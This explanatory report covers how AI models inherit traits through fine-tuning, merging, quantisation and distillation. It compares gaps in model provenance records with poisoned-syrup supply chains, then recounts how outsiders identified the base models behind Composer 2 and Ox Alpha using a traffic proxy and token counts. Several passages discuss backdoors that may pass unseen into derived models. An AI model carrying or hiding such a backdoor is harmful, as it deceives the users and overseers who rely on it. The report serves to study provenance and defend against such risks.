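# Tracing hidden model ancestry through layered AI supply chains

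## How models are built from other models, and how their ancestry gets lost

An AI model's ancestry is all the models it derives from, whether its developer reused their weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or trained it on their output. Few developers train a large model from scratch, because doing so takes a great deal of computing power and data. Most take a model that somebody else has published, change it and publish the result, which the next developer may change in turn. A commercial product can be four or five such steps removed from the model that supplied most of its abilities, and the company selling it may not know what that model was. The product may still have flaws from the original model, such as a bias or a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger).

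### From base model to product

A model's weights, usually billions of them, sit in ordinary computer files. Anyone who has the files can copy them exactly, alter them or blend them with the weights of another model. The model that a developer starts from is the base model, and what the developer makes from it is a derived model. An invented chain of five tiers shows the usual methods. (A tier is one step at which somebody takes something in, changes or relabels it, and passes it on.)

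A laboratory trains the first model, Alder, and publishes its weights. A medical software firm then trains Alder further on doctors' letters, a process called fine-tuning, and publishes the result as Alder-Clinic. Fine-tuning changes the weights only a little. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) points out that a fine-tuned model even keeps mostly the same ordering of neurons, the network's small computing units, as its parent. Traits that the new training doesn't affect, such as Alder's grammar and general knowledge, stay about the same, and quite possibly so do its flaws. A variant of fine-tuning that needs less computing power leaves Alder's own weights frozen and trains a small extra set, called an adapter, that works alongside them.

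At the third tier a hobbyist wants Alder-Clinic's medical knowledge in a friendlier tone, and merges it with Alder-Chat, a fine-tune of Alder that someone else made for conversation. A merge is a model whose weights somebody computes by combining the weights of two or more others, without any new training. Write B for Alder's weights, and c and t for the changes that the two fine-tunings made to them. An equal merge is then

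½(B + c) + ½(B + t) = B + ½c + ½t.

The merged model contains half of each fine-tuning's changes to the weights and all of Alder's original weights, although the hobbyist may never have downloaded Alder. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), which describes a tool that infers ancestry from weights, states that every mainstream merging method is linear or nearly so. More elaborate methods therefore use much the same arithmetic with different fractions. Halving a change to the weights does not necessarily halve its effect on behaviour. A backdoor inherited from Alder-Clinic might work fully in the merged model or not at all, and nobody can tell which without testing that model.

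Next a volunteer quantises the merge, storing its weights at lower precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware. A model with seven billion weights takes up roughly 15 gigabytes at the usual precision. Bin Adil and Aamir examined a four-bit copy of one such model, Mistral-7B, that takes up 4.4 gigabytes. Quantisation rounds every weight but involves no further training. On a scale where 1 means that two sets of weights point in the same direction and 0 means no relation, the copy scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

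Finally, a company downloads the four-bit copy, writes standing instructions for it, and sells it to clinics as an appointment assistant called FrontDesk. The weights do not change at this tier. But customers use FrontDesk through a website and never receive the files, so an outsider who wants to know which model it was built from can examine only its outputs.

Distillation differs from all of these because it trains a model on another model's answers without copying that model's weights. A competitor might put a hundred thousand questions to FrontDesk (the teacher) and train its own small model (the student) on the answers. The student is still a descendant of Alder, since its behaviour comes from Alder's through the training data. If the competitor started with some other published model, as is common, the student has two sets of ancestors, one through weights and one through data. Comparing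 weights can at best reveal the first set, which is why Bin Adil and Aamir exclude distillation from their tool's scope.

### Tracing backward and tracing forward

If FrontDesk starts telling patients to take a medicine at ten times the right dose, an investigator has to work backward from the product to find the source of the fault. It might be the company's instructions, the rounding, the merge, the doctors' letters or Alder itself. At every tier, the investigator needs the name of the parent model, or both parents if there was a merge, and a copy of each to test. If the merged model gives the wrong dose and neither of its parents does, the search can stop there.

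Now suppose a researcher finds a backdoor in Alder and has to trace it forward to every product that contains it. This is harder than tracing one product back to its source, because the researcher needs every path instead of a single unbroken one, and can't know when the list is complete. Alder's laboratory has only a download counter, not a customer list. A gap high in the tree also hides everything below it. If the hobbyist never said what went into the merge, the researcher can't trace Alder to the merge, its quantised copies or FrontDesk, however careful the volunteer's records were.

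Horwitz and colleagues propose recording such relations in a single graph called the Model Atlas. Each point is a model, and each arrow is a change of weights from parent to child. With a complete graph, both tasks would only require following arrows, and anyone who found a bias in one model could add a warning to all its descendants. The graph is very far from complete, mostly because of how people publish models.

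### One optional line on a model's page

Most open models are published on the Hub, a website run by Hugging Face. Each model has its own repository, a folder with the weights and the files needed to run them. The uploader can add a model card, a text file that describes the model and opens with a block of labelled entries for software to read. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains that the uploader fills in the `base_model` entry with the identifier of the base model, or a list of identifiers for a merge. The site detects whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a quantised copy or a merge, unless the uploader specifies this. It shows the base model on the new model's page and lets visitors search for models derived from a given model. Hugging Face also suggests putting quantised copies in their own repository and using `base_model` to link them to the original.

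This entry helps somebody trace a fault when uploaders have filled it in, but they don't have to. Hugging Face's own course material, *Building a model card*, states that cards are not required to publish a model. The site also doesn't check the entry against the weights, and Bin Adil and Aamir describe the whole record of which models were fine-tuned from which as "almost entirely on the honor system". The four relation types in the documentation don't include distillation. An uploader who trained a student model on FrontDesk's answers could list those answers as a dataset if they are on the Hub, but has no standard way to record which model generated them.

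The literature has confused the share of Hub models that lack a model card with the share that lack a documented parent. Horwitz and colleagues reported that over 60% had no model card, though elsewhere in the same paper they put it at over 50%. Bin Adil and Aamir repeat the 60% as the share without documented parentage. The earlier paper's separate figure for parentage is higher, with more than 70% of about 1.5 million models in 2025 having no documented parent.

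A later count gave a similar result. In *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) collected the records of all 2,556,240 models on the Hub on 3 February 2026. They looked for parents in the models' tags first and then in several other fields, and found usable derivation links for 750,495 models, or 29%. Not every model without a link has a parent, since some are trained from scratch and a good many repositories must be tests or abandoned experiments. Neither count separates these from derived models whose makers left the parent field blank, so the share of models with an unrecorded parent is uncertain.

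Knowing the parent model also doesn't show how the developer changed it. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of the entries for licence and for method of derivation were empty, and proposes software that guesses the missing entries from a model's other files.

A longer chain is more likely to have a gap in its record. Three links connect the volunteer's four-bit copy to Alder, by way of the merge and Alder-Clinic. If each uploader independently had a 30% chance of filling in the field, all three links would be recorded in only 2.7% of such chains (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). The real figure is probably higher, because many upload programs fill in the field automatically, so some branches are well documented from top to bottom. Other branches, including some with popular models,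 are blank. The last step, from the four-bit copy to FrontDesk, happens outside the Hub, where there is no field to fill in.

### Many models, few families

The Hub is growing too fast for anyone to fill the gaps by hand. It held 2.43 million public models at the start of 2026 and 2.96 million at the end of July, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (华尔街见闻, 2026), a Chinese financial site's article on Hugging Face's summer report. *Hugging Face最新报告* (凤凰网, 2026), another Chinese news article, reports that the number had passed 3 million by the autumn report. In September 2026, programs that identified themselves as AI agents created about one in seven of the site's new repositories of all kinds, so in some cases a program filled in the form or skipped it.

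According to the summer report, as cited by 华尔街见闻, 85.6% of these models have been downloaded fewer than 200 times in total, and 1.5% of the repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads. This makes forward tracing somewhat easier, since about 44,000 repositories would cover nearly all downloads. But download counts can greatly understate use, because a company can download a model once and serve it to a million customers.

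Descent is also concentrated. In the network that Wei and colleagues reconstructed, the largest connected group holds 299,490 models, 43.7% of the total. It includes both BERT and GPT-2, which Google and OpenAI trained separately. Two such families can be connected only if some model lists parents from more than one family. The network contains 270,177 adapters, 243,502 fine-tunes, 124,908 quantised copies and 14,455 merges. Merges are a small share, but they are one reason a model may belong to two families.

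The largest family at present is Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Constellation Research, an analyst firm, quotes Hugging Face's summer count of 151,448 models derived from Qwen, 2.6 times the total for Meta, with Google at 82,506. About 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives were appearing each day. By the end of November the count had passed 170,000, 凤凰网 reports. Alibaba gave a far higher number in August, when it told Fortune (2026) that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives. It may be counting models on other sites or using a looser definition of a derivative. If someone found a serious flaw in a widely used Qwen model, Hugging Face and Alibaba would be best placed to say how many models it might affect, but their totals differ by a factor of about two.

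A developer's name or nationality is a poor guide to which models its own model was built from. According to 华尔街见闻, most of the open models with over 100 billion weights that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, quantised, converted or adapted versions of Chinese ones. The owner of the account that people download from may not have trained any models either. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyses five years of download records and describes a new layer of intermediaries who quantise, fine-tune or repackage other developers' models. Among models less than a year old in August 2025, lmstudio-community, an account that publishes quantised copies, had the most downloads, with 16.4% of the total. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had 9.6% and Qwen's own account had 4.6%.

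The same study found that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. When a developer does not publish the data, outsiders usually cannot check whether some of it came from another model.

### What a medicine passes through

Drug makers have worked with layered supply chains for much longer. A medicine begins as raw material, which may be an industrial chemical, a plant or animal tissue. One factory turns it into the active ingredient, the substance that treats the illness. Another combines this with inactive ingredients, such as the liquid in a syrup or the powder that gives a tablet its bulk, and makes the finished medicine in numbered batches. These firms often buy through brokers, who may relabel a drum and resell it without opening it. The goods come with a certificate of analysis, in which the supplier states that somebody tested the batch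 and what the tests found. The next firm can repeat the tests or trust the certificate.

Repackagers on the Hub have a role similar to that of brokers in the medicine trade, and a model card serves some of the purposes of a certificate, though usually with less testing behind it. In both trades the buyer cannot see the defect, because a contaminated tablet looks like any other and a model with a backdoor behaves normally until the trigger appears.

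Drugs are especially useful for comparison because their supply-chain failures are well documented. After medicinal syrups, the blood thinner heparin and the blood-pressure drug valsartan were contaminated, officials who had the power to enter factories and demand documents published accounts of what had failed and at which tier. Disputes over AI models have seldom been investigated or documented this way. Bin Adil and Aamir, looking back on three such disputes from 2024 and 2025, remark that each investigation depended on somebody with the right skills happening to have a free weekend.

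Unlike a drum of solvent, a model can be copied exactly and without limit. A bad drum runs out, and a recall can in principle collect what remains, but when a developer deletes a model's original weights, the copies stay on other disks. Exact copying also helps investigators, because a test result for one copy holds for every identical copy, whereas a sample from one drum is weak evidence about the next.

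The other difference is that later training can change an inherited trait. A poison in a syrup usually remains the same poison at every later tier, but fine-tuning may remove a model's flaw, weaken it, or just hide it from the usual tests. Merging and quantisation can also alter it. A perfect forward trace from Alder would therefore list the models that might have the backdoor, and somebody would still have to test each one.

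## Glycol-poisoned syrups: certificates passed on without a test

The liquid in a medicinal syrup is often glycerin or propylene glycol, which people can safely swallow. Ethylene glycol and diethylene glycol, which are used in antifreeze and brake fluid, look much the same and cost less than half as much as propylene glycol, but swallowing them can destroy the kidneys.

In 1937, diethylene glycol in an American medicine killed 107 people, many of them children, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance document *Testing of Glycerin, Propylene Glycol, Maltitol Solution, Hydrogenated Starch Hydrolysate, Sorbitol Solution* (2023). The agency links the contaminated syrups of 2022 and 2023 to more than 300 further deaths in at least seven countries. In the outbreaks it reviewed, the syrup makers had relied on their suppliers' certificates of analysis instead of fully testing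 the ingredients they bought.

### Indonesia: a false name on the drum

A criminal court in Kediri, East Java, reconstructed one such chain in a 373-page ruling against four officials of the drugmaker Afi Farma. Inquirer's *Indonesian court papers reveal chain of events* (2023), a Reuters story, describes the chain tier by tier.

In 2021, pharmaceutical-grade propylene glycol ran short worldwide. CV Samudera Chemical, a small supplier of soap ingredients that was struggling during the pandemic, began repackaging industrial ethylene glycol and selling it as propylene glycol. The firm downloaded the logo of Dow Chemical Thailand, a major supplier of the real product, and put it on the drums. Samudera's chief executive, Endis, testified that propylene glycol was expensive and hard to get, and that he had not known the drums would end up in medicine.

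The buyer, a distributor called CV Anugerah Perdana, issued certificates of analysis that cleared several batches for pharmaceutical use without testing any of them. Samudera had only put a false label on an industrial chemical, but these certificates made it a medicine ingredient on paper.

Another supplier, PT Tirta Buana Kemindo, stood between the distributor and Afi Farma, according to the record of a later case published online by Indonesia's Supreme Court, the Mahkamah Agung. The exhibits include Tirta Buana's purchase orders to Anugerah Perdana, its delivery notes to Afi Farma and 16 certificates of analysis in the name of Dow Chemicals Pacific. Tirta Buana also ordered propylene glycol from other traders, so genuine and fake drums may have reached Afi Farma with much the same paperwork. In November 2022, Indonesia's drug regulator, BPOM, revoked the licences of Tirta Buana and a second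 supplier after finding that both bought from general chemical distributors without the necessary checks (Taylor, 2022, *Asia-Pacific Roundup*).

Afi Farma used the ingredient in 70 batches of syrup. According to The Jakarta Post's *Deadly Indonesian cough syrup was almost pure toxin, court papers show* (2023), the charge sheet concerned two deliveries between October 2021 and February 2022, in which police tests later found 96% to 99% ethylene glycol. The safety limit is 0.1%. Some later reports, including The Jakarta Post's *Court finds drugmakers at fault over toxic cough syrup, orders paltry compensation* (2024), apply the 99% figure to the finished syrup, but the charge sheet and the ruling give it for the ingredient.

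Officials counted 204 children who died of acute kidney failure. Authorities blamed other products besides Afi Farma's syrups, so the figure covers more than this one supply chain.

The courts gave the longest sentences to people in the two lowest tiers: Endis and a colleague at Samudera, and two officials of Anugerah Perdana, got ten years each. BusinessLIVE's *Indonesian company officials jailed over deadly cough syrup* (2023) reports that in November 2023 the Kediri court gave Afi Farma's chief executive and three colleagues two years each, although prosecutors had sought up to nine. In March 2024 a Jakarta court sentenced two pharmacists to four years each in the case that depended on Tirta Buana's records. Free Malaysia Today's *Indonesian court finds drugmakers at fault over toxic cough syrup* (2024) reports that in August 2024 a civil court found Afi Farma and Samudera at fault and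 cleared BPOM and the health ministry.

Afi Farma argued that nobody had required the test. Its lawyer cited a 2018 BPOM regulation that, by his account, let drugmakers use their suppliers' test results and required them to run only "identification tests", which did not cover toxicity. This defence has some merit. Indonesia's official drug standards first set a limit for ethylene glycol in 2020. Afi Farma kept following the previous edition and registered its product in 2021 without any ethylene glycol results, and BPOM approved it, "thoughtlessly" according to the court. A BPOM official testified that the agency developed its own method of analysis only in October 2022, when children were already dying.

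The judge rejected the argument, according to Erasmus School of Law's *Is the supplier or manufacturer liable when placing a lethal cough syrup*. The defence is weak because a drum that is 99% ethylene glycol contains almost no propylene glycol, so it should have failed an ordinary identification test for propylene glycol, unless the test could not distinguish the two. Prosecutors charged that the four had "consciously" left the ingredients untested although they had the means to test them.

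### Panama: a certificate with the maker's name removed

In the Panamanian poisonings of 2006, the trail was longer and information dropped out of the paperwork along the way. Bogdanich and Hooker (2007), reporting for The New York Times, followed 46 barrels from the port of Colón back to the Taixing Glycerine Factory near the Yangtze Delta, which was not authorised to make medical ingredients. The factory sold diethylene glycol as "TD glycerin", with a certificate that gave its purity as 99.5%. A former salesman told the reporters that TD stood for *tidai*, Chinese for "substitute". The letters were on nearly all the shipping documents.

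The first broker, CNSC Fortune Way, a state-owned trading company in Beijing, translated the certificate into English and replaced the factory's name with its own. It shipped the barrels in 2003 to Rasfer International in Barcelona, which copied the analysis and added its own logo. Rasfer sold them to Medicom, a broker in Panama. Rasfer's manager said Medicom never asked who the manufacturer was, and Fortune Way had never told Rasfer. The barrels then sat for more than two years, and officials said Medicom improperly changed the expiry date during that time. The 99.5% figure remained unchanged throughout, though no trader on the route tested the contents. The government plant that bought the barrels also failed to detect the poison before mixing it into 260,000 bottles of cold medicine. By May 2007 families had reported 365 deaths, of which investigators had confirmed 100.

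The brokers removed manufacturers' names so that customers couldn't bypass them and buy direct. One trader told FDA investigators that the practice was common and was called "neutralization." Since traders selling good glycerin have the same reason to do it, a missing name is poor evidence of fraud, but it makes the source much harder to find when something goes wrong.

The FDA had learned this ten years earlier, after diethylene glycol in fever syrup killed at least 88 children in Haiti. Its investigators began in June 1996 with a German broker that could not match its glycerin to a manufacturer. In a Dutch trader's warehouse near Rotterdam, they found 66 more barrels of the poison from a second shipment, which the trader had already begun to sell. The Chinese exporter at first refused to name the factory, then named it without an address. By the time an FDA investigator got inside at the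 end of 1997, the plant had shut down and there were no records to inspect.

Identifying the poison in Panama was far quicker than tracing it. Doctors spent weeks looking for an infection or a faulty blood-pressure drug, partly because a quarter of the victims denied having taken any cough syrup. Once the syrup came under suspicion, American investigators flew bottles to the United States, and the laboratory found diethylene glycol the next day. Seven months later, Bogdanich and Hooker published the poison's route, which led back through three trading companies to Taixing.

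A buyer in Panama could have asked for the manufacturer's name, and a check would have shown that Taixing was not certified to make pharmaceutical ingredients. In Indonesia, the answer would have been Dow, which was reassuring but false, and only an enquiry to Dow might have exposed it. Both chains had provenance records, but Panama's omitted the manufacturer and Indonesia's named the wrong one. A drugmaker reading either certificate would have seen nothing wrong with the chemical it described.

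### Coldrif: a certificate that may have been genuine

In 2022, poisoned syrups also killed children in Gambia and Uzbekistan. By early 2023 the World Health Organization (WHO) was asking whether six drugmakers in India and Indonesia had bought from the same suppliers, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters (*Trader 'forged' ingredient label in cough syrup case*, The Jakarta Post, 2023). The WHO had not yet named any suppliers. In the autumn of 2025, children in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh began dying after taking Coldrif, a cough syrup made by Sresan Pharmaceutical, a small company in Tamil Nadu.

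A government test report of 4 October 2025 found 46.28% diethylene glycol in the finished syrup from batch SR-13, according to a notice from the Delhi Drugs Control Department. Somebody had probably replaced most of the solvent with it, since residue from a badly washed drum could hardly account for so much. The South First's *Cough syrup deaths* reports that tests in Tamil Nadu also found diethylene glycol in the propylene glycol that Sresan had used, which places the fault in the ingredient and not in the mixing.

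The documented chain for that ingredient looks better than either of the earlier ones. The Standard's *Safety lapses, weak oversight*, another Reuters investigation, traces it to SK picglobal, a South Korean manufacturer, which exported the propylene glycol in a sealed 215 kg barrel. An Indian distributor sold the barrel to Jinkushal Aroma, which makes fragrance blends for detergents. Jinkushal's owner said he broke the seals and repackaged the solvent. On 25 March 2025 he sold some to another trader, Sunrise Biotech, which delivered 50 kg to Sresan the same day in two containers without tamper-proof seals. Neither trader had a licence to handle pharmaceutical ingredients, and both denied handling diethylene glycol.

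SK picglobal said the certificate of analysis that came with the solvent appeared authentic. If it was, it described the solvent that left Korea in a sealed barrel, but not what two unlicensed traders later poured into other containers. Even a perfect record of the manufacturer's test would not have protected the children.

The poison may also have come from outside this chain. In December 2025 India's Enforcement Directorate, which investigates financial crime, alleged that Sresan bought industrial-grade materials in cash and without invoices "to avoid creation of records" (Rediff, 2025). If so, the Korean certificate may belong to a drum that was not used in batch SR-13. Reuters could not establish how the contamination happened or who was responsible.

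The court cases have not cleared this up. On 30 June 2026 the Madhya Pradesh High Court granted bail to two of the accused. Pahwa (2026), in *Coldriff Cough Syrup Deaths*, describes one of them as the registered proprietor of a firm supplying diethylene glycol. The News Minute's *Madhya Pradesh HC grants bail to 2 in connection with cough syrup* reports that the court noted his product was food grade and not pharmaceutical grade, an odd description if the product was diethylene glycol, a known poison. The Pioneer's *HC grants bail to two in MP toxic cough syrup case* (2026), relying on the defence lawyer, describes both men as medical representatives who only placed orders for the syrup. These accounts can't all be right, and the difference matters because a direct sale of diethylene glycol to Sresan would make the Korean barrel irrelevant.

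In early December 2026 the same court refused bail to Sresan's owner, G. Ranganathan. Kumar (2026), on the Hindi news site Jagran, reports that the defence told the court investigators had filed their charge sheet, and puts the deaths at 25. Hindustan Times' *SC rejects bail plea of doctor accused of prescribing cough syrup* (2026), which reports that the Supreme Court refused bail to a paediatrician in November, puts them at 26. None of these rulings decides who put the poison in the solvent.

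When Tamil Nadu's inspectors went to the factory on 1 October 2025, they found 39 critical and 325 major violations. Two state health officials told Reuters that nobody had inspected it since 2023, though the rules require annual checks. The WHO's alert that month covered Coldrif and two other Indian syrups, Respifresh TR and ReLife, each from a different company, according to RAPS's *WHO raises alert over DEG contaminated cough syrup* (2025). The problem therefore extended beyond one factory, though nothing in the alert shows that the three companies shared a supplier.

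### Testing what is in the drum

Regulators now expect the manufacturer of the finished medicine to test every delivery for the two poisons. In the United States, this follows from general manufacturing rules, under which a drugmaker must hold back each lot of an ingredient until it has tested representative samples from each shipment, using a specific identity test if one exists. The FDA's 2023 guidance, which replaced a 2007 version, explains how to apply these rules to glycerin, propylene glycol and similar liquids.

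An identity test confirms that a substance is what its label claims, and a weak one can miss the poison. The official American test for glycerin has three parts. The first passes infrared light through a sample and checks which wavelengths it absorbs. This shows that glycerin is present, but the FDA warns that it is unsuitable for detecting either of the toxic glycols. Somebody who ran only this part could approve glycerin containing a dangerous amount of diethylene glycol. The second part, gas chromatography, turns the sample into vapour and separates it into its components, so the laboratory can measure each poison individually down to the limit of 0.10%. In the third part, the laboratory examines the same chromatography results further.

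The FDA also recommends sampling every container, because it has seen contamination vary widely between containers. In Indonesia, BPOM took twelve samples from Samudera's drums of supposed propylene glycol and found ethylene glycol in ten. An inspector who had tested only one of those samples would have had a one-in-six chance of declaring the stock clean.

The test requires no knowledge of the supply chain because it examines the liquid itself after the last handover. Gas chromatography would have failed the Panamanian barrels whatever names were on the certificate. It would also have failed the solvent in Coldrif, whether that came from Korea or from an unrecorded cash purchase. A test further up the chain gives less assurance because the contents of the drum can change afterwards. The FDA also asks manufacturers to know who made and who repacked each ingredient, and asks repackers to issue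 certificates that identify the original maker. That information helps to find other buyers of a bad lot, but manufacturers don't need it to keep the lot out of a syrup.

A company that builds a product on a downloaded model is in a similar position to the syrup maker. It can test the copy it plans to use, whatever the model card states and however many people have repackaged the files. But chemists know which two poisons to look for in a solvent and how much is too much, while a developer who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't know the trigger and has no agreed equivalent of the 0.10% limit. Drug testers don't always know what to look for either. The adulterated heparin of 2007–08 passed the standard tests.

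### What the test costs and why people skipped it

Most of the expense of testing comes from opening every container, running the laboratory work and keeping stock idle until the results come back. How heavy that expense is depends on a company's place in the supply chain. Rasfer paid $9,900 for the 46 barrels and sold them for $11,322, a margin of $1,422, or about $31 a barrel. If, for illustration, sampling and testing cost $100 a barrel, testing all 46 would cost $4,600, more than three times what Rasfer made on the deal. Spread over the 260,000 bottles that the Panamanian government filled, the same tests would cost less than two cents a bottle. A broker with margins like these has a strong incentive to pass the certificate along without testing. The manufacturer can afford the test, and it is the last company able to stop the poison before it goes into a medicine.

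Yet the manufacturers didn't do it either, although they had been advised to. In February 1997, after the Haiti poisonings, experts at a workshop in Washington called for better testing of ingredients and for certificates that would let users trace a product back to its maker. The WHO made similar recommendations the next year. Scientists also developed a cheaper and more accurate test for diethylene glycol, which Bogdanich and Hooker note was available before the Panama poisonings. In June 2007, while the deaths in Panama were still being counted, a trade publication still ran an article about glycerin under the headline *To test or not to test?* (Outsourcing-Pharma, 2007).

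Drugmakers probably skip the test partly because it nearly always finds nothing. One with honest suppliers can skip it for twenty years and save money every time, and the certificate makes this look reasonable because it is a written claim that somebody has already done the test. In the Panama case, each trader could assume that the one before had done it. Possibly nobody had, since it has never become public whether the Taixing factory ran the analysis on its own certificate.

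Weak enforcement also contributed. BPOM approved a syrup without the results it should have asked for, and Tamil Nadu went about two years without inspecting a factory that had a record of penalties. The United States has been stricter lately, with FDA warning letters citing untested incoming materials significantly more often since 2023, according to ECA Academy's *Testing for ethylene glycol, diethylene glycol and methanol*. The increase may only mean that inspectors now look for the problem, but the letters show that companies were still skipping the test after the deaths of 2022.

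The remedy also relies on the manufacturer wanting to know what it is buying. If the Enforcement Directorate is right that Sresan was deliberately avoiding records, a duty to test its ingredients would have changed little unless an inspector checked.

India has since added a control further upstream. Business Standard's *CDSCO mandates digital batch-wise clearance for high-risk pharma solvents* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the national drug regulator, the CDSCO, made digital clearance compulsory for every batch of high-risk solvent, and that drugmakers warned of delays and interrupted supplies. The warning deserves some attention because a shortage of genuine propylene glycol gave Samudera its opening in 2021. The system can also cover only declared batches, so it would miss industrial glycol bought for cash or sold as a soap ingredient.

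## Composer 2 and Ox Alpha: finding the base model behind a hosted product

Customers of a hosted AI product never receive the model's files, so they depend on the company to tell them what runs on its servers. Twice in 2026, outsiders identified the origin of such a product before its supplier named it. In March they found that Composer 2, an American coding model, was built on a Chinese one. In August they worked out who had made Ox Alpha, which its developer had released anonymously. Both times they relied on technical details that a more careful supplier could have hidden.

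### An identifier in Composer 2's traffic

Cursor sells a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. On 19 March 2026 it launched Composer 2, a model for programming. In the launch post, Cursor called the model "frontier-level" but did not say what it was built from, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*. The omission affected many people, because Cursor has more than a million daily users and about 50,000 business customers, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

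Within hours, a developer who posts as Fynn found the base model, VentureBeat reports. Fynn routed the editor's traffic through a proxy, a program that showed each request on its way to the server. One request contained the model's full identifier, `accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`. Anysphere is the company behind Cursor, and Kimi K2.5 is an open model from Moonshot AI in Beijing. The letters "rl" stand for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes rewarded behavior more likely. The digits 0317 look like a date, March 17, two days before the launch.

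Fynn remarked that Cursor should at least have renamed the model. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, Composer 1.5, and soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well, so a later attempt would have found nothing. The Decoder instead credits Moonshot employees with discovering the base model. Both may have happened, but VentureBeat's account is more specific and includes the string itself.

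A company can give a model any identifier it likes, but Cursor settled the matter by confirming the base model. Lee Robinson, its vice president of developer education, did so within hours, and co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss". On 20 March Moonshot posted that it was proud to see Kimi K2.5 "provide the foundation". Its statement, which Willison (2026) reproduces, added that Cursor used the model through another company, Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership. VentureBeat concludes that nothing was stolen, but suggests that Cursor may not have met the licence's attribution requirements at first.

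The chain therefore has three tiers. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 and published the weights. Fireworks provided a platform for training and running the model. Cursor trained it further, renamed it and sold access to it. Unlike the glycerin traders who supplied Panama, the companies in this chain knew what they were handling and where it came from, and only the customers were unaware.

### What a quarter of the compute means

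According to VentureBeat, Robinson's defence was that only about a quarter of the computing power spent on Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base, and the rest into Cursor's own training. The Decoder reports it as a quarter of the *pretraining*, the first phase, in which a model learns from a large body of text. These are different quantities, and neither article gives the figures behind the fraction.

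In either version, the fraction measures how much work each company did, not how much of Kimi's behaviour survived. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company started from Kimi K2.5's 1.04 trillion weights and continued training them on a large collection of data, mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks in simulated Cursor sessions, updating all the weights. The only part it initialised from scratch was a set of extra layers that make the model produce text faster.

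Cursor rewarded correct and concise code, clear communication and sensible use of tools, so Kimi's programming habits have probably changed a good deal. Its answers about Chinese history may have changed very little, since coding seldom involves the subject. A backdoor, if Kimi had one, may also have changed very little. If the trigger never occurred in Cursor's data, no reward or penalty would have acted directly on the hidden behaviour, however long the training went on.

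Cursor's next model shows how little we can learn about a base model from its share of the compute. Composer 2.5 came out on 18 May 2026, built from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint, with 85% of its total compute spent on Cursor's own training, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026). If Cursor calculated both figures the same way, the base's share fell from 25% to 15%, and Cursor's own training grew from 3 times the compute spent on Kimi (75 ÷ 25) to 5.7 times (85 ÷ 15). Even if Cursor trained on code until the base's share fell to 1%, the model might still answer history questions as Kimi does.

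An experiment by the research firm CTGT gives some direct evidence that a base model's behaviour can outlast later training. The firm distilled a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek into GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, to see whether the student would pick up the teacher's political censorship. *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship* describes a test with 152 pairs of prompts, each matching a Chinese topic with a comparable one from elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor. Four other AI models scored the answers. The teacher's answers to the sensitive questions were seven standard deviations from what the firm expected, but the student still answered like its American base.

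This experiment used one teacher and one student, and it provides no direct evidence about Kimi. Still, its result makes it harder to assume that three quarters of the compute removed three quarters of the inherited traits. Robinson's figure is a fair reply to the charge that Composer 2 was just Kimi under another name, and The Decoder notes that the two models score differently on benchmarks. But the figure offers little reassurance to someone worried that Composer 2 inherited a particular flaw from Kimi.

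### What Cursor disclosed afterwards

Sanger promised that, for the next model, he would name the base from the start. Cursor's technical report, published the same month, already named Kimi K2.5 as the base of Composer 2. Rush also named it in a shorter post, *A technical report on Composer 2*, and thanked the teams behind Kimi and Fireworks. According to Cursor's report, the company chose the base by comparing candidates on how well they predicted Cursor's own code, what they knew about programming and how well they kept track of a program's state. It also considered how efficiently they would run. These criteria are sensible for a coding product, but none would reveal a backdoor.

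The base model of Composer 2.5 is also public, but *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the additional pretraining and fine-tuning data as undisclosed. Customers can therefore trace the model's weights back at least one step, but they can't tell which other models, if any, wrote some of the additional data.

Some companies have named their base model from the beginning. *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha* reports that the legal AI company Harvey described its first model, Tenet, as a fine-tune of Kimi K3 when it previewed Tenet in the summer of 2026. Harvey released neither weights nor a model card, so outsiders had to take its word for that as well.

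### Ox Alpha's token counts

On 20 August 2026, a free model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to models run by many companies. OpenRouter's listing, *Ox Alpha* (2026), said that a third-party provider had developed the model and had "chosen to remain anonymous during this preview". The provider kept users' prompts and the model's replies but promised not to train on them. The model topped OpenRouter's usage chart, with more than twice the traffic of DeepSeek.

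Asking the model about its origin was no use, because its system prompt (standing instructions that users don't normally see) told it to identify itself strictly as "ox-alpha", from an undisclosed organisation, and not as any other model. Dejan's *Ox Alpha is GLM* reproduces the prompt.

The best clue came from how services count text. A language model processes text in tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. A program called a tokeniser splits the text, and tokenisers differ between developers. A Thai sentence might come to 14 tokens with one and 23 with another. Because services usually charge by the token, they report the count for each request. An investigator can send a text to the unknown model, then run the same text through published tokenisers to see which gives the same count.

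davedean (2026), in *Identifying Pony Alpha*, had used this method in February on an earlier anonymous model. CTGT applied it to Ox Alpha with eleven probes, including Thai, Korean, Arabic, emoji and isolated Chinese characters. All eleven counts matched the vocabulary of the GLM-5 models made by Zhipu, a Beijing company also known as Z.AI, according to The Next Web's *The stealth model that beat DeepSeek belongs to Zhipu*.

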